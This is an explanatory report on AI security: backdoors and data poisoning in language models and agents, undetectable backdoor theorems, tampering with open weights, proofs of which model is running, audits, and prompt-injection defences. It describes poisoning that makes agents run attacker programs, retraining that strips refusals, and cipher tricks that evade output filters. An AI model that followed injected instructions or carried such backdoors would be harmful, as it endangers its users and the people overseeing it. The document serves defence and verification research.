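The attack was meant to make a model write normally until a trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

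The percentage probably matters so little because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model nothing new about the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the chat model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

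These results suggest that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

But a model that writes gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

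Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

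The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the file-path trigger, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The rare-string trigger worked on only 10.5% of requests, even in the largest agent. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean agents on standard benchmarks, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

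Hijacking an agent apparently takes far more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish, at least in small models, so the two studies together do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. In the second study, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run, and the researchers did not test the file-path trigger at that level. However, success rose with model size, and nobody has published such an experiment on a model as large as commercial ones.

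Poisoned documents are difficult to filter out because they can read like ordinary technical prose. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check the agent's commands before they run, which works regardless of the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A contractor who trains a model has far more power over it than a stranger who posts documents that may end up in its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

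They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that such backdoors exist in two settings, which differ in what the auditor can see.

In the black-box setting, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the classifier. If some inconspicuous digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the backdoored classifier approves the loan, whatever the original classifier would have decided. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

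In the white-box setting, the auditor also sees every weight and all the training data. The proof covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. An honest company draws these weights from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret direction to an input flips the sign of every first-layer output, which flips the network's answer.

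| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has | Answers to queries | All the weights and the training data |
| Which models can carry the backdoor | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems, or a problem about graphs called planted clique, are hard |
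| What an outsider learns from an input and its backdoored version | Nothing that helps with other inputs | The key itself |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, although much of modern cryptography relies on the first and on lattice problems. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely largely on lattices.

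An auditor who does not trust whoever trained a model therefore cannot rule out every backdoor by examining the finished model. Examination is still useful, because careless attackers leave traces and many real backdoors are detectable. But a clean report shows only that the auditor's methods found nothing, so a provider that has to protect a high-risk system against poisoned components cannot rely on inspection alone.

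The theorem also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose honest training produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored classifier. If it could quickly certify the honest one, it would efficiently tell the two apart, which contradicts undetectability. So no fast, sound verifier could certify the honest classifier, even though it is robust.

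Evidence about the training process can help when inspecting the finished model can't reveal tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the contractor could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from, because the white-box attack changes only those numbers. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also work only if the customer can specify the training program, and a bank that hires a contractor for its expertise usually can't.

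### Stronger and weaker versions of the theorem

The white-box proof uses one-layer networks, which are very different from commercial models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the lattice-based version of the construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key gives the backdoor's owner no advantage even though the backdoor is undetectable.

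Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers never stretch or shrink differences too much. The owner of the key can change any input substantially while hardly changing the output, and no one else can do this efficiently. The backdoored and honest networks are statistically so similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

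Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those in use. They planted backdoors in ready-made image classifiers, including vision transformers, by adding a faint pattern to the weights of the final layers and hiding it under random noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors did little better than guessing.

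The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean classifier that has had similar noise added, not with the original. An auditor might therefore notice the noise without being able to tell whether it hides a backdoor. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy could notice a loss at the upper end.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can learn any trigger rule the attacker plants. To plant the rule, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns it from labelled examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples.

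Kaneko's defender must start with examples of the trigger, for instance from an investigation after an attack, so the result does not help anyone discover that a backdoor exists. But a carmaker that has found enough blue squares could work out the general rule instead of blocking each new sticker separately. This limit does not apply to a contractor who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers.

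### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no one can detect. It compares this to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs because it removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise.

Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47, which is 67, and for 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, without ever asking for 20 + 30. The program could also give a wrong answer to one of the random questions, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the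 most common result.

This works because the known structure of addition connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules such as small decision trees. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolates. The proofs assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can check with random samples, but the defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed.

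No such formula connects the label of one traffic-sign photo to the labels of others, so the carmaker can't use this method. Randomised smoothing queries the model on points near the input, so it fails if the attacker has corrupted that whole region. Retraining on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, but Choudhary and colleagues found that it worked inconsistently against theirs. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network so that the usual form of further training leaves its weights unchanged.

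### Outvoting the poison

Developers who control training can guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned data by training many models on separate slices of the dataset. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one slice by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, trains one model per slice, and has the models vote on each new input. Each poisoned example enters only one slice and can change only one model, so k poisoned examples can change at most k votes.

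Suppose a carmaker trains 15 models, and for a certain photo 11 vote "stop" and 4 vote "80 km/h".

| Poisoned examples | Worst possible vote, "stop" to "80" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 4 | Stop |
| 1 | 10 to 5 | Stop |
| 2 | 9 to 6 | Stop |
| 3 | 8 to 7 | Stop |
| 4 | 7 to 8 | May become 80 |

Each poisoned example can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result is therefore safe against

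> k ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

Here the gap is 7, so k can be 3. If the gap is even, the largest k produces a tie, and the guarantee depends on the tie-breaking rule. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the usual rule, which picks the label that comes first in a fixed list. Deleting an example also counts as one change. Altering an example can count as two, because the altered version may belong to a different slice.

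The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, unless the trigger would fool the models even without poisoning. Such a trigger is an ordinary adversarial example, which the vote doesn't protect against.

More slices allow more votes, but each model then learns from less data. On simple handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, whose photos are harder to learn, the figure was only nine, for a training set of 50,000. The 2022 paper conjectures that if a good learner needs n examples to master a task, a training set of N examples can tolerate, with any defence, at most a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N ÷ n. If so, voting is about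 as good as any defence can be, apart from a constant factor.

This defence does not scale to the first stage of training a language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need about 500 models that all gave the same answer. Each would learn from 0.2% of the text, so it would be much worse than a single model trained on all of it. Every answer would also take 500 times as much computing.

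Voting is more realistic for later stages with smaller datasets. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the guarantee to generated text and tests voting against an attack meant to make a small model mention a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. At the lower of two randomness settings, the Starbucks attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% against a vote of 20 models. No certificate covers that much manipulated data, since 20 votes can guarantee an answer against at most ten changes. Voting seems to work better in practice than the certificate guarantees, but that extra protection may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the vote.

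### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Anyone who downloads open weights can change them directly, without poisoning the training data. A developer can publish a signature that lets users confirm their copy is unaltered, but it doesn't stop attackers from altering their own copies. Ordinary refusals offer little protection, since retraining on a few harmful examples can weaken them.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a safeguard called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes how it works. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model for several steps on harmful material. The developer then measures how harmful the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack is less effective. A later safeguard, SEAM,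 is meant to make harmful retraining damage the model's general abilities.

Both prepare the model only for attacks the developer simulated, and an adaptive attacker can choose others. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that modest changes to an attack, such as different retraining settings, could defeat TAR and a similar safeguard, both of which had looked durable in their developers' tests. They concluded that even evaluating such safeguards is very difficult, and that evaluations can easily mislead people about how durable the safeguards are. The 2026 paper tested TAR and SEAM and found that simple attacks are enough to defeat them.

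*TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the problem to inconsistent testing, since each research group chooses its own attacks and measures. Developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers report only several hundred for the best ones. *TamperBench* offers a common set of nine attacks, including retraining in other languages and retraining on jailbreaks, and applies them to 21 open-weight models. This makes safeguards easier to compare, although developers can prepare for these attacks, as they can for any fixed test.

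### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still have the explanation stored in its weights, so an attacker only has to retrain it to stop refusing. If the developer removes the relevant material from the data before training, the attacker also has to teach the model the procedure.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers ran these tests themselves, and outside testers have often contradicted such self-reported results.

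A count of steps can also make an attack sound harder than it is. Retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes roughly a day on a single modern AI chip, so the main obstacle is collecting the text. Someone who already has good text may not need to retrain the model, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

Filtering is harder when the dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in the data for a middle stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks, and removed it from both but kept the general programming material.

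The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as many tasks. But the released model still outperformed its predecessor, so filtering cancelled only part of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can presumably work out much of hacking by itself. The scores also do not show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by retraining the model.

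### Can public weights meet a duty to resist tampering?

The argument that open-weight models cannot resist tampering is that an attacker has unlimited attempts and needs only one to work. The attacker can then upload the altered model for everyone else, and the developer can't recall it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a commentary from December 2025, calls the guardrails of open-weight models trivial to remove and misuse more or less impossible to prevent with current techniques. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

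Developers of open models could arguably meet a duty to resist tampering if it demanded only what safeguards can achieve. No safeguard can make misusing a model harder than building an equally dangerous one without it, for example by training a different open model that has no safeguards. A developer that makes tampering that hard has done all that resistance can do. Filtering the training data might achieve this for some subjects, if the attacker would have to gather the same rare material either way. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That may make a release worth its risks, but it doesn't make the weights harder to alter.

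Retraining removes refusals so easily that the first case holds for them. The second case holds for knowledge the model lacks, but only against a stated attacker and for a limited time, because retraining methods improve while the published weights stay the same.

A workable duty would therefore apply before release and cover what an attacker could turn the model into. The developer would give an outside team a copy of the weights, a fixed computing budget and the best available material, and let it try to restore the dangerous ability. The developer could publish the weights only if the restored model stayed below an agreed limit, with a margin to allow for better methods later. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the team would measure how much retraining it takes to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%. Somebody would also have to decide whether 81% was already too high.

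## Showing that the running model is the one that was assessed

Testing a model, proving something about it or trying to retrain it gives evidence only about the version the assessor examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

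Suppose a hospital pays a supplier for an assistant that summarises patients' letters for doctors, and the supplier runs it on its own servers. In March an independent assessor tests the assistant, partly with hostile instructions hidden in letters, and it passes. In September the hospital wants to know whether its doctors are still using the model that passed. The supplier may have switched to a smaller model to save money, or an intruder may have altered the weights, and in either case the summaries would probably still look fine.

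### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

Tamper resistance makes a system hard to change, while tamper evidence makes changes detectable. A locked cabinet makes a medicine bottle harder to tamper with, and the foil seal under the bottle's cap shows whether someone has opened it. Access controls on the supplier's servers, like those the EU's Code of Practice calls for to protect model weights, are a form of tamper resistance.

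People often confuse tamper resistance with tamper evidence. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes digital signatures as making models "tamper resistant", whereas OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind the same signature format, promises only "tamper-evidence". OpenSSF's term is better, because a signature helps only if somebody checks it before using the model.

### Hashes and signatures

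The easiest check is to compare hashes. In March the assessor runs the weight files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the assessor can get the September files, hashing them takes minutes, and a match shows that they are identical to the March files. The assessor has to trust only the hash function and its own notes.

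A hash does not show who made a file, which is what signatures are for. Signing a model in OpenSSF's format works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the whole manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
3. A recipient checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest, as the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains.

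A valid signature proves to anyone who has the files that the holder of a particular key signed exactly those files. The recipient has to trust that the key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen it. How much trust this takes depends on the kind of key, and OpenSSF's format allows several. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate in any name, so the recipient needs another way to find out whose it is. With Sigstore's "keyless" option, the signer logs in to an existing account, and the recipient relies on the account provider to have checked the login.

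Signing adds almost no overhead, and NVIDIA now signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. The signature lets the hospital's supplier confirm that it downloaded what the developer released. But the hospital never sees the files, so the supplier could keep a validly signed copy and use another model to answer the doctors.

### Records of origin

Even a harmless change to a model's files breaks the hash match. If the supplier compresses the weights to save memory, for example, the assessor needs a record of where the new files came from.

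In a GitHub discussion, the user ralphbean distinguishes two such records from the signature. A provenance record describes how a model was built, and a bill of materials lists its components, including training datasets and any model it builds on. The supplier's provenance record might identify the compression program that produced the September files from the March ones.

Such a record is only a signed statement, so the assessor has to trust whoever signed it. Even a true record shows only where the model came from. Compression can break a property that the original model had, so the assessor still has to repeat at least some of the tests. An accurate bill of materials can likewise list a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents. The bill becomes useful once somebody discovers the poison, because users can then look up which models were trained on that dataset.

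Cryptographers are trying to replace some of these statements with proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" that takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of a language model's training data.

### Hardware attestation

The hospital's real question is what the supplier's servers are running. Remote attestation answers it with a signed report from the hardware. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, describe its basis as a "root of trust", such as a secret key in isolated memory. A typical check goes like this:

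1. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. This software in turn hashes the model's weights and refuses to run any others.
2. The assessor sends the server a random number, so that the supplier cannot reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the software's hash together with the random number.
4. The assessor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the one from March.

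This is not enough if the supplier can alter the software in memory after the chip has hashed it. Confidential computing prevents that by running the software in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the machine that the server's owner cannot read or change from outside. The supplier could also run the assessed software on one server for inspections and different software on the servers the doctors use. To prevent this, the enclave can generate an encryption key and include it in the signed report. The hospital then encrypts its letters with that key, so only the attested enclave can read them.

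Anyone can check the report if they trust the chip maker and trust that the chip's key stays secret, even from a supplier that can open the server and attach equipment to it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers had broken some enclaves, but argued that an attacker would still need relatively extreme measures.

Using an enclave can add little computing time. In an experiment they cite, training a small image classifier took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside. Enclaves have been tested less on large models. As of January 2026, the nonprofit OpenMined had tested enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

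### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on a trusted chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to a reply, showing that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) used an early version of this idea, in which the proof includes calculating the hash of the hidden weights.

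The hospital doesn't have to repeat the whole computation, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the supplier claims that A × B = C. The hospital picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

> A × (B × r) = C × r

If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing A × B in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, and the check takes 75 million. Modern proof systems use related random checks throughout the model. The commitment prevents the supplier from changing the weights to suit the check.

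Two systems from November 2026 show the progress so far. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for open-weight models. The FlashProve figures are mostly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
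|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Time to prove, on one GPU | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
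| Time to check, without a GPU | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios use different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is the more efficient system. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes of preparation for each model, which is enough for roughly 16 million requests.

This is very fast progress. A year earlier, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical and estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model that FlashProve handles in seconds.

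The hospital could demand proofs for a random sample of summaries, picked after it receives them, instead of for every one. If the supplier used a cheaper model for 10% of summaries, its chance of passing 50 checks would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. At FlashProve's speed, 50 proofs of 1,024 tokens take less than eight minutes.

The main obstacle is that the proofs cover a different version of the model from the one companies normally serve. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests the server handles at once. Both systems use exact integer arithmetic instead. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model prefers a different next token from the 16-bit original at 7% to 9% of positions. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times. Ticong notes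 in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice at every token. The supplier would therefore have to serve the integer model, and the assessor would have to test that version in March. The quality loss may be tolerable, since Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

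The hospital would also have to check what each system's proofs cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser criterion, but it still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. A summary could lose its last line, about a penicillin allergy, and pass. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

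Mistakes in the software are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference verifier are sound. The fast verifier has not been proved sound, though it has agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all match.

Proofs can cover test scores as well as replies. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove that a model with private, committed weights achieved a stated score on public inputs. The hospital could then check the March result without trusting the assessor's arithmetic or seeing the weights, but it would not learn whether the developer had trained the model on those inputs.

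Weaker checks are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the supplier commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model with the older system zkLLM. But it reveals some of the weights, and checking a single path can miss cheating elsewhere. An assessor who holds the weights can also rerun some prompts and compare the outputs, allowing for differences in rounding.

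### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

Hashes, signatures, attestation and these proofs all rest on cryptography. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of it is weaker than people had thought. The companies did not say which methods are affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and they aim to move their own systems to unaffected post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, in the first half of 2027.

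If the weaknesses affect an older signature method, someone might eventually forge a developer's signature on retrained weights. The assessor's hashes are probably safe, since one of the NIST standards builds its signatures from common hash functions. Attestation could take the longest to fix, because some keys and signature methods are built into chips. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency advised agencies to isolate and monitor any system they cannot repair immediately.

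### What can change while the weights stay the same

Besides its weights, the hospital's assistant has a system prompt requiring it to treat letters as information and never as instructions, a filter that removes suspicious text from incoming letters, and a tool that looks up the current patient's records. Suppose the supplier shortens the prompt, switches off the filter because it is slow, and lets the tool read every patient's records. A hostile letter is now far more dangerous, even though the weights are unchanged.

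| What the supplier changes | Hash of the weights | Attestation of the server | Proof for each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shows, if the assessor gets the files in use | Shows | Shows |
| System prompt | Does not show | Shows, if the chip's measurement includes the prompt | Shows, if the hospital can check the full prompt |
| Filter | Does not show | Shows, if the filter runs in the enclave | Shows only if the hospital compares the letter with what the model received |
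| Tool permissions | Does not show | Does not show, if another server sets them | Does not show |

The assessor can close some of these gaps in March by hashing the prompt, the filter and the configuration as well as the weights, and requiring them all to run inside the enclave. Even a small correction to the prompt would then require a new assessment, unless the assessor specified which changes are minor enough not to need one. Suppliers often want to keep their prompts secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover a prompt without disclosing it and that work with ordinary floating-point serving. Tools are harder to include because they often belong to someone else, such as the company that runs the hospital's records system.

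If every component matches, these methods give the hospital a strong guarantee that it has the same system as in March, but no guarantee that the system behaves well. If a contractor planted a backdoor before the assessment, even one that no efficient test can find, the developer can still sign the model, the chip can still attest it, and every reply can still come with a valid proof, including the reply that the backdoor's trigger causes.

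### Claims that an outsider can check

The second sense of "verifiable", in which an outsider can check what a developer says, draws heavily on the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, and distinguished this from formal proof. They also observed that narrow properties are easier to verify than the general ones that society cares about. For example, "this server runs the model with this hash" is a much narrower claim than "this assistant is safe for patients". A checkable claim also helps little if nobody checks it, and a hospital may have no one whose job that is.

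Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper on auditing assigns that job to independent auditors and defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which they estimate at $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, auditors take most of what the company says on trust. At the second, for about $1 million or more, auditors confirm that the audited model is the deployed one by developing statistical signatures of its behaviour. For the hospital, an assessor could send the same few hundred prompts in March and September and compare the replies. This needs no special hardware, but a small change to the model might not show in the replies, and a supplier that recognised the prompts could route them to the old model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the second level does not catch sophisticated fraud.

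The fourth level assumes the company is determined to cheat, and it relies on hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs. It would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called it not yet feasible but possible by late 2027 with heavy investment. The uses they envisioned include verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Anthropic likewise suggests that proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, research groups discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to cover the amount of computation used in training.

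Rival governments would have more trouble trusting the hardware than a hospital would, because one of them may control the company that makes the chips. The fourth level therefore includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. A government could also attest every server it declares and run a forbidden model on undeclared servers. Signatures and proofs from the declared servers would not reveal the others, so Brundage and colleagues add unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

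## Protecting agents by design rather than by training

A hostile email can manipulate an agent without changing any of its hashes or signatures, because the email alters only what the agent reads. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in messages, but adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences of that kind. Developers can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little damage.

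### Why instructions and data mix

When an agent summarises an email, its software joins the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the email's text into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Markers can show where the email begins and ends, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions between them. But nothing in the calculation stops the email's text from affecting the prediction, because the model has to use that text to write the summary.

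Prompt injection therefore has no equivalent of the SQL injection fix, which keeps commands and data apart. David C of the UK's NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers who expect one may trust protections that only reduce the risk. Websites suffered years of SQL injection breaches before safe defaults became common, and the NCSC fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications.

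The NCSC prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges. This comparison leads to the design rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. For example, an agent shouldn't be able to forward its owner's mail while reading a stranger's message, because the stranger can't forward that mail.

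### The limits of filters

Many developers instead filter the model's inputs or outputs. Two theoretical results show limits on what these filters can achieve, under different assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge a model's output by its meaning. They assume that the model follows instructions well and that the user can tell it how to reply. The user can then ask for the answer in a cipher and decode it, while the filter receives only scrambled letters. Judging meaning can even be undecidable, which means that no program gets every case right. For example, whether computer code is harmful may depend on what it does when it runs.

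The argument does not rule out filters that check form instead of meaning. For example, a shop's AI assistant that can send only one of 50 prewritten replies will not give out a recipe for explosives, even in cipher.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering prompts or outputs can be computationally infeasible when the filter is weaker than the model it guards. For example, an attacker could lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to open. A filter that has to decide within a second can't distinguish it from a harmless request locked the same way, but a model that can compute for a minute can open it and answer. The result doesn't rule out a filter that has as much computing power as the model, or one that can inspect the model's internal workings.

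A filter that stops most attackers is still worth having. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a security component can't support a strong guarantee if it works only with some probability, because a patient attacker will eventually get past it.

The agent's actions, such as the choice of a recipient, are easier to check than the text it reads.

### Information-flow control

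Information-flow control labels every piece of data and restricts where data with a given label can go. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything the software computes from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. A summary of nine colleagues' emails and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

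Such labels can support a property called non-interference. Let T be everything trusted, such as the owner's request, and let U and U′ be any two versions of the untrusted text. If A is the agent's protected actions, such as sending mail, non-interference requires

> A(T, U) = A(T, U′)

The wording of a stranger's email then cannot influence those actions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so A stands for the probabilities of the possible actions.

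The equation has the same form as local robustness, with every possible inbox as the set of permitted inputs. Proving local robustness requires analysing the network's arithmetic, but non-interference follows from where the software lets untrusted text go, so the size of the model doesn't matter.

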